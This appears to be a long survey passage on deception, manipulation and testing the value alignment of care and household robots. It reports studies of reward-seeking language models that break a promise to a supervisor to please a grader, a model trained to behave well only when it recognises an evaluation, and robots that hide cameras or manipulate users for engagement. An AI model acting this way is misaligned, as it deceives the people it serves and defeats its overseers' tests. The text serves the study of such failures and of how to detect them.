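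Danaher worries most about hidden state deception, and calls it betrayal. Companies sell companion and care robots as something like friends, and users come to share routines and memories with them. Danaher argues that this creates duties of loyalty to the user that a vending machine wouldn't have. The manufacturer can't excuse a concealed camera by saying the robot was loyal to the manufacturer.

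### Whether harm or intent matters

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that people can be deceived even when nobody intended it. They focus on the person who is deceived, whereas some philosophers hold that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. For example, some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby and will give up their own bed so that it can sleep well, although the manufacturer made the doll as a children's toy and did not intend anyone to believe this.

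Sharkey and Sharkey think that whether a deception is wrong depends on its likely effects. A robotic seal that calms an anxious person may deceive them and still do them good. But an older person may confide in a robot without realising who else will get the information, and relatives may visit less because the robot seems to be enough company. Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with medicines, and prohibit sensitive uses such as care until there is convincing evidence of benefit.

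Judging deception by its effects rather than by intent seems the more useful standard for care robots. If a robot was trained to maximize minutes of use and its user has stopped seeing his friends, it makes little difference to him whether anyone intended it. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame, though Sharkey and Sharkey argue that developers also bear some responsibility for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen.

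Others defend some deception as part of getting along. Danaher discusses Isaac and Bridewell, who give the example of a friend asking what you thought of their poem, and you replying that they must have put a lot of work into it. Isaac and Bridewell think robots will need to be able to deceive, and that this is acceptable when it serves a greater good, including smooth social life. But training on approval also teaches tact, and a robot that has learned to be tactful about poems may also avoid telling a user that their wound isn't healing.

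In such cases, Danaher asks whose motives the signals serve. Andriella and colleagues add that a robot may legitimately steer people towards their own goals, as long as it does so openly and they understand enough to refuse. A robot can't be open about a white lie while telling it, so any defence of the lie has to rest on something the user agreed to beforehand. Babel and colleagues would require such agreement even for milder pretences, through a conversation about which methods the system may use and for what purpose.

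They also recommend that most humanlike systems keep reminding users that they are machines. The European Union's AI Act requires systems to tell people they are dealing with AI. Such reminders address superficial states but not hidden ones, because a robot can truthfully say "Remember, I'm only a robot" while hiding that it is trying to sell its user a subscription.

### How people judge the three kinds

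In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), 498 people each read one of three short stories about a robot. They said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100, and rated their approval of it from −100 to 100.

| Kind | What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Deceptiveness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
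| External state | Told a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon | 55% | 62 | 23 |
| Superficial state | Complained of feeling sore while carrying a couch with a co-worker | 55% | 60 | −39 |
| Hidden state | Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a holiday rental | 73% | 78 | −75 |

Participants agreed with Danaher that hidden deception is the worst kind, but not that superficial deception is mostly harmless. They found the robot's complaint about soreness about as deceptive as the lie and liked it much less. Danaher could reply that this robot also fails the consistency check, because nothing else about it suggests that it can get sore.

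When asked to justify the lie, 58% of participants said that it spared the woman's feelings or prevented harm. Only 24% offered one of the common justifications for the filming, such as security, and 36% said that nothing could justify it. About 80% of those who read about the filming also named someone besides the robot as deceptive, usually the owner of the house. For each of the other stories, about three quarters or more named nobody else.

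Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so its effect can't be separated from that of the motive, since the lie was meant kindly while the filming served the owner. Readers might have judged a hidden camera that watched for falls much less harshly, and a lie that sold an upgrade much more harshly. They also weren't living with the robots. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a long-term field study with older adults, the researchers deliberately kept the robot's emotional deception mild. Only 21% of participants called the robot deceptive, and all of them had scored medium or high on attachment to it, so recognizing the deception evidently didn't keep them from growing fond of it.

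### When matching values raises trust

Users can't see a robot's objective, but designers might hope that users would trust a robot more when it shares their values and less when it doesn't. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues tested this in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). In their task, a person searches a series of sites that may contain threats. At each site, a robotic adviser recommends going in with or without an armoured robot. Using the armoured robot prevents injury but takes time, so the relevant values are the weights placed on health and time, which add up to 1.

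In the simulation, a recommendation succeeds if it turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's own weights. Expected trust is

$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where each success adds a fixed amount to $\alpha$ and each failure adds a fixed amount to $\beta$. When threats were common, in 70% of sites, a cautious person paired with a risk-taking adviser ended up with very little trust in it. When threats were rare, trust stayed high even if the weights didn't match. Bad advice seldom had consequences, so the person had little reason to notice it.

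Trust could also be low when the weights matched. It was generally very low when the person and the adviser were both extremely cautious, especially at lower levels of risk. Suppose both put 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time, and an injury and a delay each lose 10 points before weighting. Using the armour always loses 1 point, for the delay. Going without it loses 9 points if there is a threat, or 2.7 points on average if the chance of a threat is 30%, so the adviser rightly recommends armour. But at 7 sites in 10 there is no threat, so the armour wastes time and the person counts the advice as a failure. If successes and failures count equally, trust settles near 0.3. A care robot that recommends a walking frame every morning has the same problem, because on nearly every day its user wouldn't have fallen without it.

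Bhat and colleagues then ran the task with 24 students. The risk was fairly high, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites. Each participant worked with three advisers. One kept its own weights and assumed the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's weights and used them to predict the participant's behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third, the adaptive adviser, learned the participant's weights and adopted them.

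| Measure | Own weights | Learned but didn't adopt | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the participant's weights raised trust by about half and lowered the workload, while learning the weights without adopting them had almost no effect. Performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each participant's stated priorities, didn't differ significantly, although participants felt they had done better with the adaptive adviser. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices with every adviser, and that the adaptive one simply agreed with them more often.

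Trust therefore measured how well aligned the adviser seemed. An adviser that guessed what each participant was about to do and recommended it would presumably have earned at least as much trust, even if it never weighed health against time. Falling trust is still a reason to investigate, because a persistent mismatch reduced trust in the adviser when risk was high. High trust is weaker evidence, particularly in a household where little goes wrong.

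### Manipulation with and without a plan

Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them, mainly to serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than the interests those people would endorse on reflection. They distinguish two ways a personalised robot can come to do this. The first, intentional manipulation, begins at the design stage, when a company makes engagement or compliance the goal and picks persuasive techniques to achieve it.

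Unintentional manipulation develops later, as the user model and the user influence each other. Suppose a robot offers a man word puzzles because he once seemed to enjoy them. He does them because they are what the robot offers, the robot records that he likes puzzles, and it offers more. This cycle may even change what he wants, as the previous section described, although no one chose that outcome.

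Judging such a robot by engagement or acceptance, as companies usually do, makes the problem worse, because a robot that successfully manipulates its users scores well. Evaluators have to compare the robot's influence with the user's own goals, which takes much more work than counting sessions. Little research has focused on manipulation, which was the main topic of only one of the 43 papers in the review by Abbo and colleagues.

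Andriella and colleagues recommend that designers restrict emotional appeals unless the user or a key stakeholder has explicitly allowed them. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which such an appeal worked. A small humanoid robot tried to influence people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. It influenced them significantly more by saying it would be happy if they used its guess than by citing its computer vision system, even though the emotional appeal contained no information about the jelly beans.

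### What a body adds

A voice assistant could make the same appeal, so it matters whether a physical robot has more influence. Andriella and colleagues collect evidence on both sides. A review of 65 studies found that people generally perceived physical robots more favourably than virtual versions, and that a body could also improve task performance. In one experiment, people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from the same tutoring by voice alone or on a screen. The healthcare studies comparing robots with tablets, described in the previous section, also suggest that physical robots have an advantage.

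Two other studies found no significant difference in trust ratings, one between a robot and its virtual counterpart and the other between a robot and a smart speaker. Among children playing a game, giving the character a physical body made no significant difference to how attractive or involving they found it. They enjoyed the physical version more only when it also gestured.

In the first of the two trust studies, people's trust in the robot tended to grow over later sessions. In the second, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after it had failed, even though they trusted the two equally. So a body may affect what people do without affecting what they say about trust, and a single session may be too short to show this effect. A robot can also act on a wrong conclusion itself, for example by putting the walking frame away, whereas a speaker can only give bad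 advice that the user would have to carry out.

### A finding from language models

Researchers have less evidence about whether training itself can teach a system to serve whoever scores it. The clearest recent result concerns language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automatic *grader* scores the model's answers. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that pursues high scores behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intend.

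To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

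| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in favour of the grader grew from 16 points to 78. A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. A second test of honesty, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Other tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did on average, but on some sets the change was small or uncertain.

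These percentages don't carry over to robots. The tasks were mostly programming, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another. A robot that only learns weights for minutes and laptops has no representation of a grader, so it can't work out what a grader would reward. A robot whose decisions come from a language model could do so, and if its maker keeps training it on household ratings, the user becomes the grader and the robot may learn to please the user in ways that don't help them.

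The logic of the experiment does carry over. When a robot's user and its grader want the same thing, watching the robot do it provides no evidence about which of them it serves, however long one watches. The tester has to create situations in which the user and the grader want different things.

### Signs that separate the cases

Suppose a man who lives alone with a care robot has painful knee exercises to do. The table shows what the robot would tend to do under four objectives.

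| Situation | His interests | His approval | Time spent with the robot | The maker's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He asks for the football results | Reads them out | Reads them out | Reads them out | Reads them out |
| He hopes to hear that he can skip his exercises | Explains the cost and lets him decide | Says he can skip them | Suggests a game instead | Offers a paid exercise course |
| A friend invites him out during a game | Encourages him to go | Encourages whatever he seems to prefer | Asks him to finish the game | Doesn't mind, unless the game is a paid one |
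| He asks about an upgrade he doesn't need | Advises against it | Says what he wants to hear | Recommends it if he would use the robot more | Recommends it |
| He is asleep and would never know whether it checked the stove | Checks | Skips the check if it takes effort | Skips it | Skips it |

The first row is useless as a test, although most days consist of moments like it. Suppose his daughter thinks the robot is equally likely to serve his interests or to seek his approval. A thousand cheerful readings of the football results should not change her estimate. If a robot that serves his interests would be frank about the exercises 90% of the time, and one that seeks his approval would be frank 20% of the time, a single frank answer should raise her confidence that the robot serves his interests to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Two independent frank answers would raise it to about 95%.

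A robot that served the clinic's targets would also tell the man to exercise, so its frankness alone doesn't show that it serves his interests. To tell the two apart, she needs a case where the clinic's targets and the man's interests diverge, such as a day when his knee is swollen and he should rest. It also helps to switch from counting his ratings to counting the nurse's. If the robot's advice about the knee then changes and nothing else has, the advice was following the ratings. Both tests assume that the robot doesn't recognise that it is being tested, a problem that a later section discusses.

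The man can't easily run most of these checks himself. He enjoys being told that he can skip his exercises, and he can't see whether the robot checks the stove while he is asleep. Someone else has to read the robot's records, with the man's permission, and look for days when pleasing him and helping him required different actions.

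## Writing a short test of value alignment

Searching a robot's records for relevant situations can take months, and some important ones may never have come up. A tester can instead choose the situations and find out what the robot would do in each. Driving examiners do this in a half-hour test of someone who will drive for decades. Brown and colleagues, whose definition of alignment appeared in the first section, call the design of such a test *value alignment verification*. They want the shortest possible "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot.

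### Limits on false passes and false fails

A test $T$ is a set of questions with an answer key, which comes from the user's reward function. The tester can make two kinds of error, passing a misaligned robot or failing an aligned one. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest test that keeps both errors rare:

$$\min_{T} |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{aligned} P(\pi' \text{ passes } T \mid \pi' \text{ is not } \epsilon\text{-value aligned}) &\le \delta_{\text{fpr}}, \\ P(\pi' \text{ fails } T \mid \pi' \text{ is } \epsilon\text{-value aligned}) &\le \delta_{\text{fnr}}. \end{aligned}$$

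Here $|T|$ is the number of questions, and the two limits must hold for every robot policy $\pi'$ that might take the test. Without the first limit, the shortest test would have no questions and pass every robot. Without the second, a tester could avoid false passes by failing every robot.

The limits don't have to be equal. After a false fail, a family spends another afternoon teaching the robot, while a false pass leaves them with a robot that may act against them for months. If $\epsilon$ and both limits are zero, the test verifies exact alignment.

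### Two questions about coffee

In the coffee example, route A takes 1 minute and passes the laptop, B takes 3 minutes, and C takes 10. The user loses 1 point per minute and 5 points if the coffee passes the laptop. Two questions are enough to test a robot in this home:

1. B or A? The user wants B.
2. A or C? The user wants A. This matters when something blocks B.

Suppose the robot loses $c$ points per minute and $p$ points for passing the laptop. It scores A at $-c-p$, B at $-3c$ and C at $-10c$. It prefers B to A if $p > 2c$, and A to C if $p < 9c$. So a robot passes the test exactly when its laptop penalty is between 2 and 9 times its penalty per minute. The table shows four robots that each lose 1 point per minute.

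| Laptop penalty | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | B or A? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −10 | A | A | Fails |
| 3 | −4 | −3 | −10 | B | A | Passes |
| 5 (the user's own) | −6 | −3 | −10 | B | A | Passes |
| 20 | −21 | −3 | −10 | B | C | Fails |

The test correctly passes the robot with a penalty of 3, even though the user's penalty is 5, because both penalties lead to the same choices in this home.

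A third question, "B or C?", would add nothing. If $p$ is more than $2c$ and less than $9c$, then $c$ must be positive, so the robot prefers the quicker of the two routes that avoid the laptop. The robot in the first section with a laptop penalty of 50 chose well until something blocked B, but it would fail the second question.

### The set of aligned rewards

The same test can be written with the features from the first section. Going from A to B adds 2 minutes and removes one pass by the laptop, so the difference between their features is $(2, -1)$. Going from C to A removes 9 minutes and adds one pass, which gives $(-9, 1)$. A robot with weights $\mathbf{w}'$ passes if

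$$\Delta \mathbf{w}' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w'_{\text{minutes}} \\ w'_{\text{laptop}} \end{pmatrix} > 0,$$

meaning that both results are positive. The user's own weights, −1 and −5, give 3 and 4, which are the number of points by which the right answer wins each question.

Each row of $\Delta$ defines a line through the origin, and only the weights on one side of it give the right answer. The weights on the correct side of both lines form a wedge. Multiplying both weights by ten keeps them in the wedge, so the tester doesn't need to know what scale the robot uses. With more features, the wedge becomes a many-sided cone, which Brown and colleagues call the *aligned reward polytope*.

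To build the test for a larger task, the tester compares the user's best action in every state with each worse one, assuming that the user's best policy follows either action. Each comparison gives one row of $\Delta$. Most rows are redundant, as "B or C?" was, and the tester can find them with linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. The remaining rows form the test. Pruning gets slower as the number of rows grows, and Brown returned to this problem with Bambroo and Marasović in *ConeCut*, a 2025 workshop paper on removing redundant preferences at scale.

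### Why matching one optimal policy isn't enough

The inequality is strict to rule out ties. A robot whose weights are both zero scores every route the same. During the test it might happen to pick B and then A, the right answers, but the next day it might pick C. Its behaviour in the test matched one policy that is best for the user, but its reward function doesn't rank that policy above any other.

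Brown and colleagues therefore require that every policy that is best under the robot's reward $R'$ is also best under the user's reward $R$:

$$\text{OPT}(R') \subseteq \text{OPT}(R).$$

The reverse isn't necessary. If the user's laptop penalty were exactly 2, A and B would be equally good for them, and a robot that always took B would serve them perfectly well. The tester would then have to leave out "B or A?", because a robot could fail for giving an acceptable answer that isn't in the key.

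### How many questions the tester needs

The length of the test depends on what the tester can find out from the robot. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action under its own reward function. They also assume that this reward function is a weighted sum of the same features as the user's. In the table, $k$ is the number of independent features and $d$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

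| What the tester can ask for | Maximum number of questions | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | $k$ | 2 |
| Its long-run values | $k(1+d)$ | 4 |
| Its preferences between paths | One for each side of the aligned set | 2 |

If the robot reports its weights, the tester only has to multiply them by $\Delta$. If it reports rewards, each reward gives one equation in the unknown weights, so $k$ well-chosen states are enough to solve for all the weights.

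Long-run values take more work, because they include everything the robot expects to happen later. The tester has to subtract that part:

$$R'(s) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V'(s').$$

Here $Q'(s,a)$ is the robot's value for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and doing its best afterwards, $V'(s')$ is its value for starting in state $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to $s'$. Working out one reward therefore takes one question about the value of the action and up to $d$ questions about the values of the states that might follow.

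The first three counts don't depend on the size of the home. The task with the ceramic cup had eight candidate features, so if the outcomes of actions are certain, at most 8 rewards or 16 values would be enough, whether the robot can be in a hundred states or a million. The number of preferences needed is harder to predict, because the aligned set has at most two sides with two features but no fixed limit with three or more. However, testing preferences doesn't require the robot to report any numbers.

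### When the robot can only show its next move

Many robots can't report weights or compare whole paths, so the tester can only put them in a situation, perhaps in a simulator, and see what they do. A short test of this kind can't certify exact alignment, even for a rational robot.

One reason is that an action shows only that the robot had no better option, and other actions may have been equally good. The robot with zero weights values all actions equally, so it can give the right answer in any state. An action also reveals little about what the robot will do next. If routes B and C both start with a left turn, a robot that turns left could be taking either, whereas a preference between whole paths shows which one it favors. The tester could avoid inference by checking the robot in every state, but Karnan (2024) points out in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and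 Preferences* that there are often too many states to check, as in driving.

Brown and colleagues therefore compare three heuristics for choosing the states. One example is a small island on a grid. The user gains 50 points for reaching a green goal square, and loses 1 point for each white land square and 50 for each water square.

| Heuristic | How it picks states | Its questions on the island |
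|---|---|---|
| Critical states | The best action beats the average action by more than a set threshold | Many, most of them redundant |
| Machine teaching (SCOT) | They lie on the demonstrations that would best teach the user's reward to a learner | Those along one path that starts near the water, several of them redundant |
| Aligned reward set | Their best and worse actions define the sides of the set | Two |

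A tester who could ask for preferences would also need two questions. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and the other checks that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

The shortest test is best only if the robot is rational and its reward depends only on the type of square. Under those assumptions, a robot that avoids water at one point on the shore will avoid it everywhere, so the critical-states heuristic produces redundant questions. But if a fault in the robot's planner makes it step off the north shore, a test with only two questions will probably miss this, while a test with a question for every dangerous square may catch it.

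For *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) independently rebuilt the method from scratch over about two months. They also tried grids where the reward was a non-linear function of the features and where the robot had more actions. They report that a small number of questions gave high accuracy, with few false passes or false fails. This is good evidence that the algorithms do what Brown and colleagues reported, though only in gridworlds.

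### When the user can't write down a reward

The tests described so far assume that someone knows the user's weights. Brown and colleagues also consider users whose values are implicit, meaning that they can tell which of two options they prefer but can't express their reasons as numbers. The user answers a series of comparisons, and those answers become the answer key for the test. Before using the key, the tester drops questions that the user may have answered by mistake, questions whose options differ too little to matter, and questions that the others make redundant.

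This approach was tried in a driving simulation. With a simulated user, the tests reached up to 100% accuracy in telling aligned from misaligned robots, and one perfect test had only six questions. In a pilot with preference labels from real people, accuracy was 72%.

A gap that large is a reason for caution about every result in this section that relies on simulated users. Real people make occasional mistakes when they answer, and they may judge a manoeuvre by features the simulation leaves out. Accuracy is also a limited measure for a safety test, because it doesn't distinguish between passing a misaligned robot and failing an aligned one. If 72% of the robots were misaligned, a tester could match the pilot's accuracy by failing every robot.

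Still, the user of a care robot has to answer the comparisons only once to make this key, and the family can then give the same exam after every software update or to a different robot.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses the same geometry to build a reward function instead of testing one. Each answer from the user rules out some weights, and the output is the region of weights consistent with every answer. This region could serve as an exam only if the user had answered the right questions. If the user had compared only A and B, the region would still contain every penalty above twice the cost per minute, including the penalty of 20 that leads a robot to take C when B is blocked.

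### Testing for every home at once

The two-question test covers only one home. Suppose the family moves, and the only route that avoids the laptop now takes 5 minutes, while the route past it still takes 1. The user, whose penalty is 5, would accept the 4 extra minutes to avoid the laptop, but the robot with a penalty of 3 would take the route past it, even though it passed the test in the old home.

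Brown and colleagues prove that two questions are enough to determine whether a rational robot is aligned across an infinite family of environments. The environments must share the same states and the same user's reward, but they can differ in which actions are available and what those actions do. Each question is much bigger than the ones discussed earlier, because the tester designs a complete environment and sees the robot's entire policy in it.

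Lotteries make this possible. On the user's scale, C scores −10, A scores −6 and B scores −3, so A is about 57% of the way from C to B. In the first environment, the tester offers the robot a choice between A and a lottery with a 56% chance of B and a 44% chance of C. The lottery is worth −6.08 on average, so the robot should choose A. In the second, the chance of B is 58% and the lottery is worth −5.94 on average, so the robot should choose the lottery. A robot that makes both choices must have a laptop penalty between 4.94 and 5.08 times its penalty per minute, whereas the earlier test allowed anything from 2 to 9 times.

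With a thousand different states, the tester would put a lottery of this kind in each one. The two policies would then contain about two thousand choices, so the test has only two questions mostly because each question is so large. If each of the robot's scores differs from the user's by at most 1% of the range between the user's worst and best states, the robot's regret in any of the environments is at most 2% of the gap between the worst and best possible totals.

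No real tester could do this. They would have to be able to build any environment, including one where a choice at the sink has a 58% chance of leading to one state and otherwise leads to another. They would also need to know the user's reward in every state precisely enough to tell 56% from 58%, and people judge small differences in probability poorly. A simulator would remove some of the building work, if the robot behaves in it as it does at home. The theorem does show that having infinitely many homes to cover is not itself an obstacle for an ideal tester and a rational robot.

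### A robot that isn't rational

A tester who checks a robot's weights or preferences verifies its reward function but assumes its planner works. Suppose a robot has exactly the user's weights, but its navigation software can't find route A when something blocks route B. The robot would pass the test but fail to deliver the coffee when B is blocked.

The answers may also be unreliable. A robot that answered at random would pass the two-question test one time in four and a six-question test one time in 64. A robot that consults a language model to decide has no stored weights and may answer the same question differently on different days. If it answers each question correctly 90% of the time, it passes both coffee questions 81% of the time.

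The tester can repeat the questions, but then the test is no longer short. To be 95% confident that a robot gets a question wrong less than 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 right answers in a row, so a test with two questions needs 118 answers. A robot with a 5% error rate would answer a question correctly 59 times in a row with probability $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%.

Robotics researchers often measure behaviour directly. Karnan regards verification as an open research area outside the dissertation's scope, but used a different check for each type of navigation. For robots that imitate a human's path, Karnan measured the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. For robots that cross rough ground, Karnan counted a trip as successful if the robot followed the operator's ranking of the terrains. For robots moving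 among people, participants filled in questionnaires about how safe and considerate the robot was.

These measures don't require the robot to be rational, but they cover only the trips that someone ran. The distance measure can also miss what the user cares about. A robot that stays within 20 cm of the demonstrated path scores well even if that deviation takes the cup over the laptop.

### A feature missing from the test

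Suppose the family has a baby, and the user would lose 6 points if the robot passed the nursery during a nap. None of the three coffee routes goes near the nursery. If the tester adds this feature to the calculation, it becomes a column of zeros:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -9 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The robot's weight on the nursery is multiplied by zero, so it can be −6, 0 or +1,000 without changing either answer. Suppose a robot with no weight on the nursery gets a perfect mark in the test, then has to choose between a 2-minute route past the nursery and a 4-minute detour. The user would score the routes −8 and −4, but the robot scores them −2 and −4. It goes past the nursery and wakes the baby, with a regret of 4.

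A robot may also pass for the wrong reason. For example, the cat's basket might be next to the laptop. A robot that subtracts 5 points for disturbing the cat but none for endangering the laptop would then score route A at −6, the same as the user.

A tester who had thought of the nursery would have included a question about it, so the difficulty is with features that nobody has thought of. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* defends linear rewards partly by arguing that designers can put any non-linearity into the features, but somebody still has to supply the right features. Explanations of a robot's reward, and the questions that Merker and colleagues' robot asks, are also limited to the features that somebody has supplied.

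The gap between the robot's features and the tester's matters more if a manufacturer trains robots on the test. A robot with only the two coffee weights can't pass without being aligned in this home, because any weights that produce the right answers also make it aligned there, but a robot that runs on a large neural network could learn the two answers and nothing else. *No Free Checker* (Yu et al., 2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, reports that the gap between a checker's accuracy and how much it improves a robot is widest when developers use the checker as a training reward. A tester can make it harder to train a robot just to pass by drawing new questions from the same user's reward, for instance by changing the routes' lengths each time.

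### A user who is unsure or mistaken

If the user's answers are mistaken, the answer key will be too. The user in the first section who hadn't noticed that the cup leaks would say they prefer A to B. The tester would then pass robots with a laptop penalty below 2 and fail the one with the right penalty.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) studied this kind of error in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about how the world works as well as what they want, and that standard methods can wrongly infer a preference from a false belief. A test can address this by showing the user how each option turns out before asking which they prefer, so they don't have to imagine what happens to the coffee.

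Accidental mistakes matter too. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a method that narrows down the possible reward functions with each batch of the user's answers. The user's true reward function is certain to remain among them only if every answer is correct. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in six questions.

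The robot's test can be short because it leaves out redundant questions, but the user's interview should probably include them, since they can reveal inconsistent answers. For example, a user who prefers B to A and A to C should also prefer B to C. If they choose C, then at least one of the three answers is a mistake or depends on something that isn't in the features.

Even a flawless key records only what the user would choose. If the man in the earlier example always picks television, every robot that passes the test will leave him on the sofa. The key will also go out of date if his preferences change.

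### A robot that can recognise the exam

Finally, the robot has to behave during the test as it does the rest of the time. The robot that takes route B only while its user is watching would get both questions right if the user gave the test in person.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The probability that a system takes action $a$, written $\pi(a \mid h, z)$, can depend on both its history $h$ and a signal $z$ that is correlated with being tested. Even an unusually tidy kitchen or a series of questions in the same format might be such a signal. Two systems with different aims can then behave identically throughout the test and differently outside it, so passing shows only that a system behaves well under the test conditions.

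To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, by ordinary supervised training. The model complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that this was an evaluation, but not consistently when the prompt only implied it. Santos-Grueiro built in this behaviour deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show how often it arises by itself. The argument also doesn't depend on deceit, because a robot that had only overfitted to tidy test kitchens would look the same to the tester.

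Santos-Grueiro concludes that more questions of the same kind won't solve the problem, and that testers need information from inside the system. If a robot stores two weights and plans with them, the tester can read them from its memory, so the robot can't answer dishonestly. But nobody can read the weights of a household task from a large language model in this way, so testing a robot built on one depends much more on the assumption that it answers honestly.

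### Auditing a system that has no list of weights

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They gave the same prompts to a model before and after training to make its text less toxic. They treated each answer from the trained model as preferred to the original model's answer, and used the noisily rational formula to infer a distribution over reward functions that would explain these preferences. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, which here come from a network that turns text into numbers.

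The auditor adds the data in rounds and tracks how much the distribution shrinks. If the distribution grows instead, the new data may conflict with the old, or the reward may have the wrong form. The auditor can also add irrelevant keywords to a prompt, which should make the estimate less certain. If the estimate becomes more confident, it may be relying on a shortcut. As a last step, the auditor can train the original model on the inferred reward. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

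This approach goes further than Brown and colleagues' test in one respect, since the auditor doesn't need the system to report anything about its objective. But the auditor gets an estimate of what the training rewarded rather than a pass or a fail, and somebody still has to compare that estimate with what a user wants. The features have no names that a family could check, and the experiments used objectives the researchers already knew. A shrinking distribution is also weak evidence that the estimate is right, as it was for the robot that misread its distracted user.

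### What no test can guarantee

The assumptions in this section might look like details that better research will remove. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that some of them can't go. Agarwal considers tests that have to cover an unlimited range of inputs and proves that no such test can have all three of these properties:

- It is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system.
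- It is *complete* if it never fails an aligned one.
- It is *tractable* if the time it takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Any two are possible together. The proof has two independent parts. The first builds on known results that checking properties of neural networks can take exponentially long in the worst case. The second is that a finite number of questions leaves some inputs unexamined, so two systems can agree on every question but differ on those inputs.

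Agarwal illustrates the second part with a system that outputs 1 for any number above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and that counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Questions at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But a tester who knows where the boundary is can ask about 0.05 itself, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Brown and colleagues' method likewise uses the user's reward to find the boundaries and puts a question on each. Agarwal's general bound applies when the boundary can fall anywhere between the questions. The second theorem assumes that no finite set of questions determines alignment, but a finite set does for a rational robot with a few known features.

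*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) interprets the result similarly. It accepts that hardness results limit the prospect of a general procedure for open-ended conditions, but notes that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. As an alternative, it suggests monitoring systems while they are in use, though it acknowledges that having people review whatever the monitors flag is hard to scale.

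A care robot's maker therefore has to decide which property to give up. Giving up soundness is hard to justify for a machine that carries hot drinks and reminds people to take medicine, so giving up completeness is more acceptable. The maker could certify the robot for a limited set of situations, such as carrying things between mapped rooms with known features, and have it stop and ask whenever it is outside them. The robot would sometimes ask when it would have chosen well anyway, and it would need a reliable way to recognise that a situation is new.

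## Testing home robots that run on vision-language models and keep learning

Many household robots use a *vision-language model* to decide what to do next. The model takes in a camera image and some text, such as a description of the robot's task, and writes out a decision. It contains billions of numbers, but none of them is a penalty for passing the laptop, so a tester can't compare those numbers with how much the user cares about each outcome. The robot may also keep a written profile of its user. A tester can read the profile, but can't tell from the words alone how the model will apply them.

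The tester therefore has to put the robot in many situations and record what it chooses. The tests in the previous section could cover a home with two questions because they assumed a rational robot with a few known features, so each answer narrowed down what the robot would do elsewhere. A robot that runs on a vision-language model might protect a laptop in the kitchen and ignore one in the bedroom. Each trial is evidence mainly about similar situations, so the tester's choice of situations and the number tested matter a great deal.

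### Writing 8,707 household dilemmas

Han and colleagues built the RobotValues benchmark to find out which values these models put first. In their opening example, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before somebody slips or try to comfort her.

Collecting thousands of such moments from real homes would be slow and intrusive, so language models wrote them. The process had five stages:

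1. The researchers drew a person from the World Values Survey, an international survey that records things like age, health, household size and occupation. They added a room and a time of day.
2. A language model wrote a scene around that person, including the robot's task, the moment when it has to choose, and the people its choice affects.
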